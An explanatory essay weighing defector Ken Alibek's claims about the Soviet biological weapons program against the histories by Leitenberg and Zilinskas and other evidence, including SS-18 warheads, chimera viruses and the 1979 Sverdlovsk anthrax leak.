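# Ken Alibek's Claims About Soviet Biological Weapons, Their Scrutiny by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, and the Weighing of Insider Testimony

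## Who was Ken Alibek, and which of his revelations have held up?

Ken Alibek, born Kanatzhan Alibekov in Soviet Kazakhstan in 1950, is a physician and microbiologist who spent seventeen years in the Soviet biological weapons program. From 1988 to 1992 he was first deputy director of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that did much of the program's secret work. He moved to the United States in 1992 and told American officials what he knew. The public knows his story mainly from a memoir, Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999). In 2012 two American scholars, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, published a 900-page history of the program. They confirm much of his account but reject parts of it, above all his claims about biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

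### The treaty and the program that broke it

In the late 1960s Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, whereas earlier arms talks had always combined them with chemical weapons. In November 1969 the United States gave up its own offensive biological program. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet and American negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer such weapons. The first states signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975 with no inspectors to enforce it.

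At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of a weapons program that had existed since 1928. Alibek and Handelman trace the idea to Yury Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Soviet genetics was badly damaged because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, had denounced it as a bourgeois discipline, and geneticists had gone to prison camps. Ovchinnikov saw that the military would pay to rebuild the field if the research could lead to new weapons. A further decree in 1973 led to the founding of Biopreparat. The project, code-named Ferment (Russian for "enzyme"), aimed in part to breed bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

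The Ministry of Defense stayed in charge throughout. Its Fifteenth Directorate ran the older military institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk and tested weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. It also set the tasks for Biopreparat, where people called the ministry "the Customer". Biopreparat had a virus center called Vector near Novosibirsk, a bacteriology center at Obolensk outside Moscow, and plants such as Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could start mass production if war threatened. The military stored the weapons, as Alibek explained in an interview for American television, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*. The ministries of health and agriculture provided more institutes. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, and in 2014 the three main military ones were still closed to outsiders.

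This system was compartmentalized, so each person learned only what his or her own job required. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, describes increasing levels of clearance. At the first, a newcomer might study how a bacterium causes disease and hear nothing about weapons. At the second, scientists were told that their work would defend the country against an American program. They learned that their work was offensive only at the third level, and got details of particular weapons and some of the connections between projects only at the fourth. Every secret activity also had a cover story, or "legend". Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, gives the example of work on a lethal virus being passed off as vaccine development. He adds that scientists in one ministry hardly ever knew what another ministry was doing.

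### Alibek's posts, and what he could see from them

In April 1975 a man in civilian clothes visited the medical institute at Tomsk, in Siberia, to interview military students who had specialized in infectious diseases. In a conversation that lasted less than ten minutes, he told Alibek, then twenty-five, that the job had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek writes that he assumed this was not the whole truth but was too flattered to care.

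Alibek's first posting was Omutninsk, a pesticide works that was also a reserve weapons plant, where he tested nutrient media for growing microbes in bulk. He then built a research laboratory at Berdsk in Siberia before returning to Omutninsk, where he became deputy director. He next ran Stepnogorsk, where he set up an industrial line that could produce anthrax in wartime. He reached Biopreparat's Moscow headquarters in 1987. A year later, as a thirty-eight-year-old colonel, he became the youngest first deputy director in the agency's history.

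Alibek visited the United States with a Soviet delegation that inspected American sites, and he came home convinced that the Americans had no offensive program. He resigned soon after, in January 1992, and emigrated with his family that October. American officials debriefed him at length, but most of what he told them did not become public until the late 1990s. On 20 May 1998 he testified before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. In *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) said he had been responsible for about 32,000 staff in 40 facilities. *Biohazard* came out the following year.

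Alibek knew a good deal at first hand, having done it, seen it or read the original documents. He knew how to grow and dry disease agents by the ton. He knew Biopreparat's institutes, people and budgets; in 1990 alone he had authority to spend the equivalent of $200 million. By his own account, he supervised weapons trials on monkeys on an island in the Aral Sea. He also knew about the deceptions because he had helped design them. In the late 1980s he oversaw a plan to move the official Soviet smallpox collection from a Moscow institute to Vector, to give Vector an innocent explanation for having the virus.

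Alibek seems to have known less about the military half of the program. *Biohazard* opens with a 1988 meeting at army headquarters, where three colonels from the unit that armed bombers and missiles asked for his help with a new task. He had never met anyone from that unit before. His own agency, he writes, "paid little attention to the details of deployment".

Scholars disagree about how much of the Soviet program Alibek could see. Smithson names him among the few top staff with access to information about the entire program. Zilinskas (2016) argues in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances for high-level decisions, and that its scientists learned some of what they knew from military colleagues, at work or socially. Alibek's memoir fits Zilinskas's account better, since he remarks in it that he could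 learn more from a smoking break than from a month of memos. People in secret organizations do learn things this way, but what Alibek heard in such conversations was still hearsay.

### What others confirmed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations in Leningrad, defected before Alibek. In October 1989 he went to the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Christopher Davis, a physician on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, helped to debrief him. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls learning of a huge and highly secret network that had operated continuously since the early 1970s. Pasechnik and Alibek came from the same agency and could have heard the same rumors, so their accounts together are somewhat weaker evidence than those of two independent witnesses.

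The inspections helped with that. In January 1991 Davis visited four Biopreparat sites with a British and American team. At Obolensk, his hosts said the light in a steel test chamber did not work. Inside, he found a heavily dented inner door. They told him that workmen had hammered the door because it fitted badly. Davis thought the dents came from tests that used explosives to turn a liquid or powder into a breathable cloud. At Vector he saw chambers suited to weapons work on smallpox.

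Russian and Soviet sources confirm the program independently of Alibek. On 19 April 1992, six months before Alibek emigrated, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had continued for some twenty years in violation of the Convention. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it, but Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that support Yeltsin's admission. They show that the leadership discussed the weapons from November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems", and that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the program while he was denying it to Western leaders.

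Some confirmation is physical. Alibek writes of twenty-ton fermenters, the steel vats in which bacteria multiply. The historian Alex Wellerstein reproduces a photograph taken inside a 20,000-liter fermenter at a plant in Kazakhstan, which would hold about that weight of liquid. Wellerstein (2012), in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, also took notes at a talk by Leitenberg, who credited the program with bacteria that resisted several antibiotics at once. On genetic engineering, then, Alibek was right about the research and about at least some of its results. The arsenal lagged behind the laboratory: according to Leitenberg, the stockpile in 1990 still held only classical, unmodified strains. (Whether Soviet scientists made a working chimera virus, one that carries genetic material from two or more viruses, is a separate dispute.)

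People check Alibek's claim about the program's size more often than his other claims, but the published figures cover different groups. The "thirty thousand" in *Biohazard* are Biopreparat employees of every kind, not just scientists. Alibek puts the whole program at more than sixty thousand people, working in research, testing, production and equipment design. Leitenberg and Zilinskas put it at 65,000, including scientists, engineers and support staff across all the ministries and agencies, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book in Strategic Studies Quarterly. Compared with their figure, Alibek's total for the whole program is, if anything, a little low. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, reaches about the same total by adding up quite different components.

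| Source | Biopreparat | Whole program |
|---|---|---|
| Alibek, 1998 | about 32,000 employees | over 60,000 |
| Alibek and Handelman, 1999 | some 30,000 employees | more than 60,000 |
| Davis, 1999 | at least 50,000 | about 65,000, with 15,000 at military sites |
| Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012 | no separate figure in the review | 65,000 |
| Smithson, 2025 | roughly 30,000 on weapons work | about 65,000, with 15,000 military and 10,000 agricultural staff |

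The totals agree more closely than their components do. Biopreparat also made ordinary medicines, so Davis may have included people whom the others left out. That can explain only part of the gap, since he put civilian work at little more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The rows are also not all independent, because Smithson lists *Biohazard* among the sources for her count. Davis's estimate is the more useful check because he had debriefed Pasechnik and walked through the buildings.

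Alibek's tonnage figures are less well supported than his headcounts. He told Congress of hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons each of smallpox and plague, but those stocks belonged to the military, and foreign inspectors have never entered its sites.

Doubts about Alibek surfaced early. In the *New York Review of Books* in May 2001, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin objected that he had relied on rumor for his account of the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. Max Perutz, a molecular biologist who had written about the controversy for the magazine, replied that he too had wondered whether Alibek exaggerated the scale of the program. British officials familiar with it, however, had told him that it was "even more extensive than described in Alibek's book". The remark carries limited weight because Perutz did not name the officials or give their figures, but Britain had been questioning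 Pasechnik for years, so its officials had their own basis for judging the program's size.

### The price of disbelief

Before 1989 Western governments had made the opposite mistake and underestimated the biological threat. Davis coined the term "nuclear blindness" for their tunnel-vision belief that only the size of a weapon's bang matters. In *The Elephant in the Room*, his 2014 testimony to a House subcommittee, Davis dated the condition from 1972 to 1989. After the American program closed and the Biological Weapons Convention came into being, he writes, experts retired, intelligence desks shut and budgets fell. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from the military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. That same year a senior British policy official still called the biological threat nebulous.

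Some of the disbelief was reasonable, because Lysenko had crippled Soviet biology. A reader of Wellerstein's blog recalled that people commonly reacted to *Biohazard* by concluding from this that Alibek could not be telling the truth. But the damage Lysenko did was a large part of why the program grew, because Soviet biologists used weapons money to rebuild their science.

Davis belonged to the intelligence staff whose warnings had met with skepticism, and his story vindicates them, so it should be treated with some caution. He himself told Frontline that before Pasechnik "we knew quite a lot of the bones". Koblentz (2009), who studies biological weapons and security, likewise judges that Western intelligence on the Soviet program was better than commonly supposed, though he notes that agencies have long both underestimated and overestimated such programs. Governments seem to have had suspicions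 but lacked the evidence, and at times the will, to act on them. Britain and the United States did not jointly protest to Moscow until the spring of 1990, some fifteen years after the Convention took effect.

### The historians and their sources

Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, and Zilinskas, of the Monterey Institute of International Studies, worked on their history for about a decade. When Leitenberg was asked about Alibek at the 2012 talk, he answered, in Wellerstein's paraphrase, that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not, and that it takes careful work to tell which.

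Leitenberg and Zilinskas had richer sources than anyone before them, though the evidence was still thin in places. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of their book from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that they interviewed about a dozen former scientists from the program, along with dozens of other sources. Most of the scientists remain anonymous because Russian law makes it a crime to disclose the program's secrets. Readers therefore cannot check who said what, or whether two informants had heard the same story from a third. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also drew on memoirs, Russian investigative journalism, and Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that came to light in 2006. Declassified American intelligence helped less, and they rate it "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only somewhat better for the 1980s.

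They had almost no one from the Ministry of Defense. Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that nobody from the ministry had yet spoken truthfully about the military program, and ten years later he reported no change. Ludgate, in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, notes that this left gaps in the history of munitions, doctrine and strategy. Alibek also had the least firsthand knowledge of these subjects, which include the missile warheads.

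## Which claims do Leitenberg and Zilinskas dispute, and on what evidence?

Leitenberg and Zilinskas dispute Alibek's claims on two subjects: biological warheads for intercontinental missiles, and chimera viruses. They flatly deny that the Soviet Union ever finished the missile system. Their known statements on chimeras reject much less than people often suppose.

### What Alibek wrote about missiles

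Alibek and Handelman's book opens with a meeting late in the winter of 1988. General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the Fifteenth Directorate, told Alibek of a decision "at the highest levels" to arm SS-18 missiles with disease agents. The SS-18 was a giant missile with ten warheads and a range of about six thousand miles. Three colonels, whom Alibek never saw again, asked how long the preparations would take, and he worked out that the existing plants could grow enough anthrax in about two weeks. New York, Los Angeles, Seattle and Chicago came up as targets at later meetings.

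Alibek has firsthand knowledge of that conversation and of his own arithmetic, but he had only Lebedinsky's word for the decision itself. The chapter doesn't describe anyone building a warhead, fitting one to a missile or testing one, yet Alibek writes as if success were assured. He says the planners had "earmarked" other diseases besides anthrax for the SS-18s, and that a single missile could wipe out a city as large as New York. A reader could easily conclude that the missiles were armed.

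In the same chapter, Alibek makes the bolder claim that by the 1970s "we had managed to harness single-warhead intercontinental ballistic missiles" for biological agents. He describes this as a finished capability and doesn't say how he knows of it. He must have learned of it from someone else, because he joined the program only in 1975, spent the rest of that decade at provincial plants, and met nobody from the unit that armed the missiles until 1988.

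### The verdict, in four wordings

The strongest denial is in the 2012 book, which the FAS notice quotes: "No SS-18 ICBM bomblet delivery system was ever completed, none was ever tested." (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and a bomblet is one of many small bombs packed into a larger weapon.) According to Wellerstein's notes on Leitenberg's talk that summer, Leitenberg said the Soviets had looked into putting biological weapons on intercontinental missiles but could not fit them. Asked about Alibek, he called the SS-18 story completely untrue, then added that the Soviets had worked on such a system without success and scrapped it.

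The second half of that answer retracts much of the first. If the Soviets worked on a biological SS-18, someone must have decided that they should, and Alibek says he heard of such a decision in 1988. Leitenberg rejects the existence of a finished weapon, which Alibek's opening chapter suggests without quite claiming.

The dates also make an abandoned project plausible. Leitenberg puts the start of stockpile destruction in late 1989, less than two years after Alibek's meeting, and the joint British and American protest followed in the spring of 1990. That left little time to develop a new kind of warhead. W. Seth Carus (2014), a weapons specialist at the American National Defense University, reports in his review for *Science & Global Security* that, according to the book, the Soviets started work on a biological cruise missile only in the last years of the Cold War. The military was apparently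 seeking weapons with a longer range at about the time Alibek describes, and ran out of time.

In his 2014 testimony to Congress, Leitenberg wrote more cautiously that "no evidence was found" that the Soviets possessed a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The four versions differ in the extent of the denial and the missiles it covers.

| Source | What it denies | Missiles covered |
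|---|---|---|
| The 2012 book, quoted by FAS | that anyone completed or tested a system | SS-18 |
| Leitenberg's 2012 talk, in Wellerstein's notes | that the work led anywhere | all intercontinental missiles, with the SS-18 as the main example |
| The 2012 book, paraphrased by Carus | that a warhead ever entered service | all intercontinental missiles |
| Leitenberg's 2014 testimony | that the historians found evidence of a warhead | all intercontinental missiles |

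The sentence quoted from the book covers only the SS-18, not Alibek's claim about the 1970s. The other three statements do cover that claim, but each has a weakness. The talk contradicts it outright, but only a listener's notes record the talk. Carus's paraphrase would still be true if engineers had tested a warhead that the army never adopted. The testimony reports only a lack of evidence. The historians' firmest denial in their own published words is therefore of the SS-18 story, not the older and bolder claim, even though Alibek was less well placed to know about the 1970s.

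### "None existed" and "none was found"

"None existed" is a statement about Soviet missiles, whereas "none was found" reports the result of a search. How far the second supports the first depends on how likely the search was to find a warhead if there had been one. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the chances are even. If the search had a 90 percent chance of turning up a real warhead, then finding nothing lowers the probability that one existed to about 9 percent. If the search had only a 20 percent chance, the probability falls just to 44 percent. (The figures are purely illustrative.)

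This search was poorly suited to finding evidence of missile warheads. The historians had almost no informants from the Ministry of Defense, which would have owned the warheads. They had Central Committee papers, but Leitenberg himself says that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so papers written for politicians might not mention a secret warhead even if one existed.

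Between 1990 and 1993, a team of American researchers preparing a two-volume study interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts about strategy. Zilinskas estimates that about 90 percent of what they learned concerned nuclear weapons and how to deliver them. The words "biology" and "biological" appear in neither volume. He attributes this mainly to secrecy so extreme that only a few people on the General Staff knew of the biological program. Since the interviewees did not mention a program that certainly existed, their failure to mention a biological warhead is no evidence against one.

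The book's claim that the SS-18 project was "never completed" is stronger than a report that a search found nothing, so it needs better evidence, such as testimony from someone who worked on the project and saw it end. Leitenberg's remark that the work began and was then dropped suggests that he had a source, but neither FAS nor Carus identifies one. The source could have been a missile engineer, or a Biopreparat scientist repeating what a military colleague had told him. The scientist would have been no better placed to know than Alibek was.

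### Which weapons are known, and how far they could reach

Leitenberg lists two types of delivery systems that the Soviet military produced, sprayers for medium bombers and bomblets for weapons dropped from aircraft. Neither could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so he concludes that the targets must have been Europe, NATO forces in and around it, and China. *Biohazard*, by contrast, describes stockpiles of anthrax, plague and smallpox meant for use against "the United States and its Western allies". Leitenberg inferred the targets from the weapons he knew about, not from a war plan, so his conclusion depends on how complete and accurate his list of weapons is.

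Carus doubts that the list is complete. He admires the book but considers the weapons themselves one of its biggest gaps. It describes only one bomblet, apparently based on an American design from the late 1950s, and one aircraft sprayer. Carus finds it "hard to believe" that so massive a program had such limited military capabilities. The Americans had developed better bomblets, though they never put them into service, and he would have expected the Soviets to adopt something better. He also mentions code names that the historians came across but could learn nothing about. He writes that outsiders don't know whether those programs came to anything, and that they may not have.

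His argument gives good reason to think that some weapons are missing from the list, but weaker reason to think that they were intercontinental missiles, because a better bomblet or a shorter-range missile would fill the gap just as well. The known weapons were also more useful than their short range suggests. Zilinskas describes how the Soviets could have used biological weapons behind enemy lines, against ports, airfields and supply depots. Many of the scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought that China was the intended target. They were guessing, since none of them had clearance for war plans, but China shares a long border with Russia, and attacking it required no intercontinental missile.

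Part of Zilinskas's analysis favors Alibek. He reconstructs how the General Staff may have thought about a full nuclear war with the United States. A contagious disease could kill many of the Americans who had survived the bombs, but only if the Soviets could deliver it to a few cities in North America. An army that thought this way would have had a motive to put germs on an SS-18. That motive makes it easier to believe in the decision that Lebedinsky announced, though it is little help in judging whether the engineers succeeded.

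In a comment on Wellerstein's post, Gregory McKenna pointed out that a nuclear exchange would have crippled American air defenses, so long-range Soviet bombers might have got through with biological weapons. His objection matters only if the Soviets had fitted such weapons to those aircraft, and Leitenberg, in his testimony, mentions sprayers only for medium bombers. Another commenter, Michael Weber, who identified himself as a retired US Army sergeant major with a doctorate, had attended two of Alibek's lectures. He respected Alibek's science but found him vague about munitions and sometimes contradictory. Weber added that the United States had given up on germ warheads for intercontinental missiles about a decade before it closed its program, because the engineering was too hard, and that the Soviets had faced much the same problems. He also thought that some of the book's information on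 munitions was wrong. These are blog comments and prove nothing by themselves, but Weber's main complaint is consistent with Alibek's career, in which he had little to do with munitions.

In May 2014 Leitenberg testified beside Davis, the former British intelligence analyst. The transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Assessing the Biological Weapons Threat* (2014), contains no challenge to the verdict on missiles, though the hearing was a good opportunity to make one in public. Davis read out a list of unanswered questions, including what had become of the "military launch vehicles" and of the plans for using "the many types of weapons that were developed". Leitenberg replied that a substantial number of the questions were answerable and that much of the material was in the book. He later answered the question about germ cultures and production instructions, saying that the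 Ministry of Defense no doubt still had them, but he did not return to the launch vehicles. Nobody at the session asked either man about missile warheads, and the chairman was hurrying to finish before a vote.

Davis's phrase "many types of weapons" sounds like more than a bomblet and a sprayer. But a launch vehicle could be a short-range rocket, and Davis said at the outset that he would disclose nothing covered by his old confidentiality agreements. The hearing therefore doesn't strengthen or weaken the historians' verdict.

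The Soviets probably started work on a biological SS-18 but probably never finished it. No known evidence supports Alibek's claim about single-warhead missiles in the 1970s, but there is less evidence against it than the book's verdict on the SS-18 might suggest.

### Chimera viruses: four separate claims

The argument over chimera viruses can be separated into four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: that Soviet scientists tried to make such a virus, that they succeeded, that the result worked as a weapon, and that the military stockpiled it.

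Alibek knew about the attempt because he had approved it. In February 1989 Lev Sandakchiev, the head of Vector, introduced him to Sergei Netyosov, a virologist in his early thirties. "We believe we can create a chimera virus," Sandakchiev said. As Alibek and Handelman tell it, the idea came from Western journals, where researchers had described putting a gene from a virus that attacks the brain into vaccinia, a mild relative of smallpox. The Western work had medical aims, such as a single vaccine against several diseases. Netyosov hoped to insert such a gene into smallpox itself to produce a virus that caused both illnesses. Alibek agreed to promote him and granted the project 100,000 rubles.

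In the spring of 1990 Netyosov reported that he had repeated the experiment with vaccinia, a mild virus, and his team moved on to smallpox. Alibek was not confident that they would succeed. He was soon busy preparing for foreign inspectors, and he writes that he "lost track of Netyosov's work". His inside knowledge therefore covers the vaccinia hybrid and only the start of the smallpox work.

The Ebola part of the story rests on different evidence. Alibek says that one aim of the program was to study whether a smallpox-Ebola weapon was feasible. But he was alarmed by a 1997 article, published five years after he left Russia, in which Vector scientists reported putting an Ebola gene into vaccinia. They described the work as a step toward an Ebola vaccine, but Alibek was sure that they were following the old plan, which used vaccinia as a safe stand-in for smallpox. He nevertheless writes that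 he has "no way of knowing" whether anyone has made a combined Ebola-smallpox agent.

American specialists were skeptical. Peter Jahrling, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease institute who had attended some of Alibek's early debriefings, called the concept of a combined smallpox-Ebola virus "sheer fantasy". Others asked why anyone would bother to combine them, since each is deadly enough alone. Alibek replied that weapons designers have never stopped merely because existing weapons were good enough. That is a fair answer about motive, but it isn't evidence that the virus existed.

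Philip Russell, a physician and retired US Army general, also doubted the claims about Ebola and smallpox. Alibek answered that he relied on Russian scientific literature. Other scientists can check that literature, but the 1997 article he cites in *Biohazard* supports only part of his claim. It reports a single Ebola gene in a mild virus, not an altered smallpox virus, let alone one that causes both diseases. The link to weapons comes from Alibek's memory of the project's purpose in 1989. His memory deserves some weight because he had signed the project's authorization. But he could not know whether scientists who had since lost their military funding still had the same purpose, and the officials who debriefed him told him so.

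### What the historians reject about chimeras

Leitenberg and Zilinskas accept that Soviet scientists tried to make a chimera virus. According to FAS, their book describes scientists who "spent years working to create a viral 'chimera'". Wellerstein's notes from Leitenberg's talk list Chimera as one of the program's five major subprograms, devoted to "exotic viral genes".

Leitenberg and Zilinskas reject the claim that the Soviet Union stockpiled a chimera. In his written statement to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, Leitenberg reports that the strains stockpiled in 1990 were unmodified, which rules out a chimera. He told the committee that the statement was "simply a precis of the book", so this can be taken as the book's position too. He explained at the hearing that the program had succeeded in altering disease agents only between about 1984 and 1990. By the spring of 1990, he said,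 the British and American governments were pressing Gorbachev to shut it down, and the new agents never went into production.

The Ministry of Defense held the stocks, so Leitenberg's access was as poor here as it was for missiles. His conclusion is still safer than the one about missiles, because the timing independently supports it. Alibek dates the start of the chimera project to 1989 and the first attempts on smallpox to 1990, which left hardly any time to make such a virus, test it and produce it in bulk before the program began to shrink. Alibek's account doesn't include a stockpile of chimeras either, so he and the historians do not disagree on this point.

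Whether anyone at Vector made a chimera depends on the definition. In the broad sense, Netyosov's altered vaccinia was a chimera, and Western laboratories had already made the same thing for medical research. The book seems to allow for successes of this kind, since a passage that FAS quotes says the program's scientists were "able to breach barriers separating species". A smallpox chimera would be far more serious. FAS and Carus report no evidence that one was made, but they don't report that the book denies it either.

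The case for a working chimera weapon is even weaker. Zilinskas defines a biological weapon as needing a disease agent, a formulation that keeps the agent alive, a munition to hold it and a way to disperse it. Even a successful smallpox hybrid in a laboratory freezer would meet only the first requirement. In 2016 Zilinskas published a table, drawn from the book, of the agents that the program weaponized after 1972. It lists eight bacteria and seven viruses, including smallpox and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, but not Ebola or any chimera. The table counts against a chimera weapon, though not decisively, because it lists species rather than strains, and the smallpox entry could include an altered virus.

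In the same paper, Zilinskas imagines how scientists might have persuaded the generals to support the program. One of his examples is a smallpox virus made deadlier with genes from a virus that causes hemorrhagic fever, as Ebola does. He then describes them as "only examples of what actually was done". Taken literally, this means that Soviet scientists did alter smallpox in roughly the way that Jahrling dismissed as fantasy, but it may mean only that they pursued work of this general sort. Zilinskas names no strain, laboratory or date there, so the sentence is weak evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the historians have refuted Alibek on chimeras.

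## Why was the same witness right on some matters and wrong on others?

Alibek was most reliable about the laboratories and plants he ran, and least reliable about weapons that other people handled. Lack of firsthand knowledge explains much of this pattern but not all of it, because a witness can repeat hearsay accurately and can drop it when better evidence appears. The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a good test of how Alibek handled hearsay, because outside scientists later reconstructed the event without relying on him.

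### Sverdlovsk: a wrong date and a possible filter

Alibek was working in Siberia when the leak happened and first heard of it two months later from a visiting colonel, over vodka. The colonel told him little more than that an accident had killed a lot of people. Later Alibek talked to people who had been at the plant and to officers who had run the cleanup. All of this was hearsay, though some of it came from well-placed people, and the plant belonged to the Ministry of Defense, not to his own agency.

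As Alibek and Handelman tell it, a technician in the anthrax drying plant removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe on Friday, 30 March, and left a note for his supervisor. The supervisor did not copy the note into the logbook, so the night shift started the dryers, which blew spores into the air for several hours before a worker noticed that the filter was missing. Alibek got the date from a colleague, a Sverdlovsk scientist who remembered hearing of the first death on the following Monday.

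Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reached a different date. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out the probable daytime locations of 66 patients. Sixty were in a narrow strip, about four kilometers long, running south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Farther along the same line, livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometers away. The wind must have been blowing along that line when the spores escaped.

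The movements of five victims, together with wind records, date the release to Monday, 2 April. The five lived and worked elsewhere but attended classes for military reservists at an army base inside the strip. According to relatives and friends, one of whom had diary notes, the classes began at 8:30 that Monday morning, and the men went home each evening. If they caught anthrax at the base, it was no earlier than that day. Between then and Wednesday, when the first known patient fell ill, the wind at the city's airport blew along the strip only on Monday, from about 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. Guillemin later narrowed the time to between 1:30 and 4 that afternoon. She also wrote that on the night of 30 March, more than a dozen victims were far from the neighborhood and the wind was blowing the opposite way.

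A cloud released that Friday night would have drifted away from the people who died, so Alibek's date cannot be right. Guillemin had shown him the evidence in July 1998, before his book came out, but he kept the Friday date and suggested that the KGB had altered the dates on the first medical reports. His suspicion was reasonable, since the KGB did confiscate hospital records. But forging medical dates would not have changed the diary notes or the wind readings that the team obtained from an archive in Colorado. Alibek also misdescribed the opposing case when he wrote that Western scientists had settled on 3 or 4 April because of anthrax's usual incubation period. Meselson's team had published 2 April and had relied on the reservists and the wind.

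Alibek's account of the filter is harder to check, because wind records and a map of victims can show where and when the spores escaped but not what went wrong inside the building. Meselson and colleagues left the cause open, and Guillemin called a missing filter "perfectly possible". In *Englund article*, a 1998 email to a US Army colonel, Meselson wrote that the distance the spores had traveled made him suspect a machine that produced a fine aerosol, rather than a spill or an explosion, though he called this "slim evidence". A dryer venting through an unfiltered pipe would fit his suspicion. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also cite Russian sources who blame a fault in a dryer's exhaust system, but those sources may have heard the same story Alibek did.

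Alibek's claim that a missing filter caused the leak is plausible but unproven. Meselson's team calculated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, which seems very little for a production dryer running for hours without a filter. But that figure depends heavily on how many spores it takes to kill a person, and experts disagree widely about that.

Other parts of his story depend on the wrong date. He says that few of the dead were women because women seldom worked night shifts. He also writes that the whole night shift at a nearby ceramics plant fell ill and that nearly all of them died. Meselson's team found 18 patients among the plant's employees, about 1,500 of whom worked by day. Alibek's account is persuasive because it is vivid and consistent, but those qualities do not make it more likely to be true.

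Alibek was right about how long people kept dying after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, but probably wrong about why. A general who had been there told him that the deaths went on for a month and a half, which is about what Meselson and his colleagues found. Alibek blamed the cleanup crews for stirring up settled spores. Meselson's team thinks that few people, if any, inhaled spores that way. Spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease, so a single afternoon's release could account for the late deaths.

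Guillemin concluded that Alibek's preference for rumor over "proven facts" threw his current reliability into question. That is a fair criticism of how he handled correction, but it is too sweeping if it extends to what he saw himself. Misdating an accident at someone else's plant is weak evidence that he was wrong about his own plant.

### Iraq, Russia and the habit of certainty

After the September 2001 attacks, Alibek spoke with great confidence about Iraq, although he had never worked on its weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* (2007) traces his statements. In October 2001 he told a House subcommittee that efforts to destroy Iraq's biological weapons capability had probably failed, and that Russian specialists had emigrated to "rogue nations such as Iraq". As the war began in March 2003, he wrote in an online discussion that there was "no doubt in my mind"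 that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

When asked about this in 2007, Alibek defended his position. He said that people who had visited Iraqi sites had told him they had no doubt there had been an offensive program. "We need to look for the traces," he said. His informants may well have been right, since Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. But a program in 1990 was weak evidence that Iraq had weapons in 2003.

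Charles Bailey, a former head of the US Army's infectious disease institute, followed Alibek's debriefings as an intelligence analyst and later became his friend and business colleague. He recalled that Alibek assumed any country with anthrax would also have smallpox, and that he counted North Korea, Iran and Iraq among such countries. Alibek was generalizing, not reporting something he had witnessed. The presence of anthrax in a country is weak evidence that it has smallpox, because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock around the world and smallpox no longer occurs in nature.

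Alibek's statements about Russia also changed. In *Biohazard* he was "convinced" that a large part of the Soviet offensive program remained viable. In September 2000 he said that the Ministry of Defense still had four active research and production sites. In November 2005, according to the Russian news agency Interfax, he said in Almaty that the Russians had stopped "all work to develop biological weapons" by the early 1990s. The third statement is just about compatible with the first, because a dormant program can still be viable, but it is much harder to reconcile with the second. The Los Angeles Times printed no explanation from Alibek, and the Interfax summary may have left out a qualification. When the newspaper asked Bailey whether the inconsistency made him reassess Alibek's earlier statements about global biological threats, he replied, "Definitely, it does," but he still called the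 debriefings on the Soviet program "very valuable".

Distance from the facts cannot explain one further episode, because it concerned Alibek's own research. In September 2003 George Mason University, where he was a professor, announced laboratory findings by Alibek and a colleague suggesting that smallpox vaccination might increase immunity to HIV. One leading medical journal had already declined to publish the work, and a second rejected it after peer review. Alibek replied that the announcement had not been his decision alone and attributed the criticism to professional jealousy. He and coauthors published a laboratory study of the idea in 2010. The work may have had some merit, but he called the results "very encouraging" before other scientists had accepted them.

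### Money and a receptive audience

The Los Angeles Times reported that Alibek, by his own count, had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts for himself or for organizations that hired him. Much of the work was meant to develop treatments that would protect against many germs at once. Representative James Saxton of New Jersey helped him, and two of Saxton's former aides later worked for Alibek's businesses. Anthony Tether, the director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hesitated to pay for more of the research, objecting that Alibek mixed several drugs together, which made it hard to tell what was working. At a hearing in March 2004, Saxton told him, "You need to be more on his side." Tether kept funding the research after Alibek agreed to run experiments that the agency's staff had outlined, and he said that some of the later work with mice showed promise.

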